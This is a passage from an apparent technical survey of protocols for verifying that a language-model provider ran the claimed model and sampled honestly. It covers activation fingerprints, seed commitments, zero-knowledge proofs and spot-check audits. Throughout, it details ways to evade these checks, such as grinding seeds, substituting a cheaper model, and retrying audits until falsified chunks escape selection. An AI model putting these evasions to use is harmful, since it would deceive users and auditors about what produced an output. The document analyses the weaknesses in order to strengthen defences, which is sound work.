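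Karvonen and colleagues' own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations instead. Both sides multiply each token's thousands of activations by the same random matrix, which reduces them to a few numbers while roughly preserving distances, and then measure the distance between the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999, and the fingerprints needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. Neither method requires a shared sampling seed.

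However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the model produces these activations when it processes the text, not that it generated the text. A provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and send matching fingerprints.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this still removes the main reason to cheat, since a provider who used a cheaper model would also have to run the genuine one. But a model processes finished text at three to five times the rate it generates text. A provider could therefore generate the text with a cheaper model, compute the fingerprints afterwards with the genuine one, and still save money.

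Fingerprints also can't reveal selection. If a provider generates 16 drafts and returns its favourite, the fingerprints will be genuine. Token-DiFR can detect this only if the seed was fixed in advance, so that just one of the drafts matches the seed.

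## How can a third party verify that the randomness was not chosen?

A provider that picks its own seed can run the model with K seeds, keep the output it likes best and publish the seed that produced it. Anyone who replays that run gets the same text, so a replay check passes. But by the log N argument, this selection allows up to log K nats of divergence from the base, or 6.91 nats with 1,000 seeds.

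The search can take much less computation than K full runs. The first token's probabilities don't depend on the seed, so a provider that wants to control only that token, perhaps because it is the yes or no that answers the question, can run the model once over the prompt and then try seeds by computing one pseudorandom number for each. Getting a token with a probability of one in a million takes about a million tries, or roughly a second on one processor.

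### Who sets the seed

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to send a nonce (a random number used only once) with the request, and for the provider to derive the seed from it by a fixed rule. This convinces the verifier but not a third party, who can't tell whether the verifier and the provider colluded. If the weights are public, the verifier could also try many nonces without the provider's help to find one that makes the model produce something embarrassing.

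The provider must fix everything else that affects the seed or the output before it sees the nonce. If the seed depends on the prompt and the provider can still add a system prompt, it can keep rewording the system prompt until it gets a seed it likes.

With commit-and-reveal, several parties set the seed jointly. Each picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash of the number and some random padding. Once all the commitments are public, the parties reveal their numbers, and the sum is the seed. If the numbers are 7 and 5 and sums wrap around at 10, the seed is 2. One honest party is enough to make the sum random, because nobody can change their number after seeing the others. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy et al., 2026) describes a lottery that works this way. However, the last party to reveal already knows the result and can withhold its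 number. If the protocol then restarts, up to three times, that party has four draws to choose from, which allows up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of divergence.

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. Anyone can look up the number later, but they have to trust the beacon's operators not to have prepared it in advance. The parties also have to agree beforehand on which number to use. Otherwise, a provider that can pick any one-minute interval from the past day has 1,440 seeds to choose from, or 7.27 nats.

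A verifiable random function uses a secret key to turn an input into a random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. Each input has only one valid output, so the key holder can't try several. But a key holder who can influence the input can still try different inputs, which Yeoh and colleagues call grinding. If the provider holds the key and the verifier supplies a nonce as the input, neither can steer the result unless they collude.

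Yeoh and colleagues propose verifiable random sampling to remove this dependence on a fixed function. It uses a quantum computer and a blockchain:

1. The hash of the latest block determines a set of random quantum circuits.
2. The provider runs the circuits on a quantum computer and posts the measured strings of bits before a deadline.
3. The verifier calculates how likely those strings were. Ideal quantum samples favour the likelier strings and score about 1, while ordinary guesses score about 0.
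4. The verifier combines the strings with a second, secret random input to get a nearly uniform number.

An ordinary computer could fake a high score by simulating the circuits, but the method assumes this would take longer than the deadline allows. Under that assumption, a high score shows that the strings contain fresh randomness, even if the provider and the client who requested the circuits are both dishonest. The verifier uses the first result posted after a set time, because otherwise the client could start several runs in parallel and pick the best.

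Yeoh and colleagues can also use rejection sampling to turn the uniform numbers into samples from any target distribution. This would be impractical for whole texts, because nearly every random string of tokens would be rejected, but it could supply a language model's seed.

| Source of the seed | Who must be honest | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce | The verifier | The verifier can try many nonces |
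| Commit-and-reveal | At least one party | The last party can withhold its number |
| Beacon | The operators | Someone may choose the interval |
| Verifiable random function | Either the key holder or whoever sets the input | The key holder may influence the input |
| Verifiable random sampling | The verifier | Simulation may be faster than assumed |

Different outputs also need independent seeds. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) points out that servers adding random noise to statistics to protect privacy can correlate their noise even if each one's noise has the right distribution. A text provider could do the same with seeds. Suppose the base answers yes or no with equal probability, and the provider arranges the seeds so that two answers always agree. Each answer on its own has no divergence from the base, but the pair diverges by log 2, or 0.69 nats.

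### A complete protocol

A fixed seed is useful only if the verifier can check that the provider used it. For a verifier who can't rerun the model, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a cryptographic proof that covers a whole answer, including the sampled tokens and the point where the text stops. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Commit.** When a developer releases a model, a public registry records a hash of the weights and another of the fixed constants in the calculation. Anyone with the weights can recompute both.
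2. **Fix the seed.** The client sends a prompt, the decoding rules and a 256-bit nonce. The seed is a hash of all three and the weight commitment.
3. **Generate.** The provider runs the model in integer arithmetic, in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result.
4. **Prove.** The provider commits to the intermediate values and proves that they follow from the weights, the prompt and the seed.
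5. **Check.** The verifier compares the commitments with the registry, recomputes the seed and checks the proof. This doesn't require the weights.

To draw a token, Sable gives the most likely token a weight of 4,096 and scales the others in proportion. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights are 4,096, 2,458 and 1,638, which add up to 8,192. A hash of the seed and the token's position gives a number between 0 and 1, say 0.70. Multiplying it by 8,192 and rounding down gives 5,734. A covers 0 to 4,095 and B covers 4,096 to 6,553, so the token is B, and a provider that returned A couldn't produce a valid proof.

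The answer must end with a stop token or at the maximum length, and contain no earlier stop token. Otherwise, every beginning of a valid answer would also be valid, and a provider could cut an answer off just before a warning.

The proof relies heavily on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider claims that a polynomial g(x, y) adds up to c over the four cases in which x and y are 0 or 1. The provider sends a polynomial s(x), which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = c, picks a random number r, and asks for a proof that g(r, 0) + g(r, 1) = s(r). This new claim has one fewer variable. After the last variable, the verifier only has to check the value of g at one random point against the provider's commitments. If c is wrong, any s that passes the first check must be wrong too. Two different polynomials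 of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random r almost always exposes the error. For a sum of a trillion terms, about 40 rounds are enough.

In Sable, a hash of the provider's earlier messages supplies the random points, so no verifier needs to be online. A cheating provider could change its messages and try again, but each hash it tries has at most about a 2^(−103) chance of helping it.

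On one graphics processor, Sable proved the computation of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds, and of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and the 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents at public prices. Across three models, the proofs were 106 to 477 MiB and took 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

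The integer arithmetic lowers the model's accuracy. The integer version's most likely token matched the ordinary 16-bit version's at 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity on human text was 8.3 percent higher (0.08 nats per token). On two Qwen3 models, scores in general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. If P is the original model, an evaluator still has to estimate how far the integer version diverges from it.

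Sable is also unsuitable for secret weights, because each proof reveals a little about them. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could reconstruct all the weights.

A provider can still refuse to answer when it dislikes the seed. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or reveal the nonce only once the provider is obliged to answer. Counting works because refusing is a form of rejection sampling. If the provider answers at least 90 percent of requests for a given prompt, refusals add at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, to the divergence.

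### What FlashProve leaves out

Anthropic released a system called FlashProve in the same month. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. These proofs would expose a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. Anthropic suggests they could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

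Solberg compares the two systems in detail. Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Checks sampling | Yes | No |
| Checks where the answer ends | Yes | No |
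| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| Proof size | 106–477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Overhead | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |

The overheads have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token and shows that it is the most likely one after the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard. If the provider sampled the answer at a positive temperature, neither mode reveals how many seeds the provider tried.

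### Proving random parts

A provider can save most of the cost by proving only a random sample of the computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, split a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and only then learns which chunks it has to prove. The first and last chunks are always included, along with s of the other M = 161. If b of those are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

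1 − C(M − b, s)/C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the recorded run s was 3, so the chance of catching a single false chunk was 3/161, or 1.9 percent. With s = 20 it would be 12.4 percent, and with eight false chunks as well, 66.3 percent. At 1.9 percent, it takes 37 independent audits to reach an even chance of detection and 160 to reach 95 percent. The five chunks took 1,259 seconds to prove with software that Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) presented in *DeepProve*.

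The provider must not be able to choose the audit's random seed either. If a hash of the provider's commitments decides which chunks to check, the provider can falsify a chunk, see which chunks are selected, and retry until the falsified one isn't among them. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. At that rate, a provider could evade an audit that caught 99.9 percent of attempts in about 12.5 seconds on average. They therefore require a nonce or a beacon value that arrives after the provider has registered exactly one set of commitments for the request. Their system covers only greedy decoding, so it doesn't check sampling.

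Another defence is to check so many samples that retrying is futile. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project rather than Anthropic's, checks ordinary floating-point inference, including sampling. If at least half of the computation is false and the verifier checks 105 random pieces, the chance that all of them are correct is at most 2^(−105). Even a provider that makes 2^64 attempts therefore succeeds with probability at most 2^(−41). But the default settings allow just under half of the generated tokens in every response to break the sampling rule. Lowering that threshold to 10 percent raises the total number of samples across three separate pools from 315 to 2,073, and would still leave 200 tokens of a 2,000-token text unprotected, far too many for a useful bound on divergence. Song also states that the system doesn't stop a provider from grinding its own nonce.

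*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on verifiers instead of proofs. The verifiers run the model once over the finished text on their own computers and compare its activations with the provider's. Verifiable random functions choose both the verifiers and the positions to compare. Verifiers commit to their results before revealing them, so they cannot copy each other's. If 5 percent of positions are false, comparing 20 random ones finds at least one false position 64 percent of the time.

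Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1 percent as much compute as inference, but they calculate this as the prompt's share of all tokens. That gives 1 percent for a 10-token prompt with a 990-token answer, and 50 percent if the prompt and answer are equally long. The throughput that Karvonen and colleagues measured for checking text suggests 20 to 33 percent.

The scheme also depends on most verifiers in the network being honest. If 30 percent are dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 16 percent of the time, so disputes can go to a newly drawn committee. Like activation fingerprints, this comparison can't show that the model sampled the text.

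*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs even less computation and follows random paths through the network. The verifier starts at an output value, recalculates it from the values that feed into it, picks one of those at random and repeats the process until it reaches the input. The paper uses paths because differences between models mostly appeared in late layers, where isolated random checks could miss them. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the formal guarantee only covers substituting a model that behaves very differently. For other kinds of cheating, the evidence is that the attacks tried in the paper failed.

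### "Proof of Sampling" and its penalties

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes a protocol in which "sampling" means randomly choosing which answers to check. It doesn't prove that anyone sampled an output correctly. One server answers a request, and with probability p a second server repeats the calculation with the same seed. If the results differ, all the servers in the network vote on who cheated, and the cheater pays a penalty.

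Let C be the cost of an honest answer, R the reward, S the penalty and r the share of servers that the first server controls. Cheating saves C, but with probability p(1 − r) an independent server catches it, and the cheater loses both R and S. Honesty therefore pays if

p > C / ( (1 − r)(R + S) ).

In their example, R is 1.2C, S is 150C and r is 10 percent, so checking 0.735 percent of answers is enough.

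This assumes that a cheater gains nothing except the saved computation. If a false answer is worth a further G to the server, the condition becomes

p > (C + G) / ( (1 − r)(R + S + G) ).

If G is 10C, the required rate rises to 7.6 percent, and if G is 100C, it rises to 45 percent. When G exceeds about 1,351C, cheating is profitable even if every answer is checked, because one check in ten goes to an accomplice. That threshold is $13.51 if an answer costs one cent to compute. The penalties may deter a server's operator from using a cheaper model to save money, but they offer little protection against an operator who wants to plant a backdoor.

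Zhang and Wang also assume that two servers' answers match only if both are honest or they are colluding. But with a shared seed and repeatable arithmetic, two servers that independently switch to the same cheaper model will give the same answer. If most servers do this, an honest server will disagree with the majority and may lose the vote. Universal cheating could then be an equilibrium too, although Zhang and Wang argue that honesty is the only one.

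The protocol also does not specify who assigns the shared seed. If the first server can choose the seed, it can use it to select the output. The second server will then reproduce that output, and both will collect their reward.

### What a proof establishes

A valid Sable proof shows that a text follows from particular weights, a prompt, decoding rules and a seed. Such a proof can also certify a limit on selection. Suppose the nonce determines 16 seeds instead of one, and the provider may return the text from any of them. The provider needs a proof only for the text it returns, including which of the 16 seeds it used. The verifier then knows that the text is one of 16 draws from P, so the log N bound applies, which is 2.77 nats for N = 16.

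This guarantee depends on treating pseudorandom draws as truly random. A 256-bit seed has at most 177 nats of entropy, but sampling a 2,000-token text with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token requires about 2,000. KL(Q||P) is the average surprisal under P minus the entropy of Q, so even an honest sampler with a random seed diverges from P by more than 1,800 nats. No practical test can detect this divergence if the pseudorandom generator is secure. The guarantee is therefore computational, meaning that any event a computer can recognise efficiently has almost the same probability as it would with true randomness. Sun and He rely on a similar computational standard for privacy.

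A proof also doesn't reveal draws made outside the protocol. A developer could send 1,000 requests with fresh nonces, receive a valid proof for every answer and publish only one. To a reader, that answer looks the same as one from a single request. A public log could help if it recorded every request before its seed existed, because the log N bound would then apply with N equal to the number of logged requests. But the developer could still use private runs to find a prompt that makes the preferred answer likely, and log only a request with that prompt.

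Finally, the proof doesn't show that P is safe. If one in a thousand programs sampled from P has a backdoor, a million programs with valid proofs will include about a thousand with backdoors.
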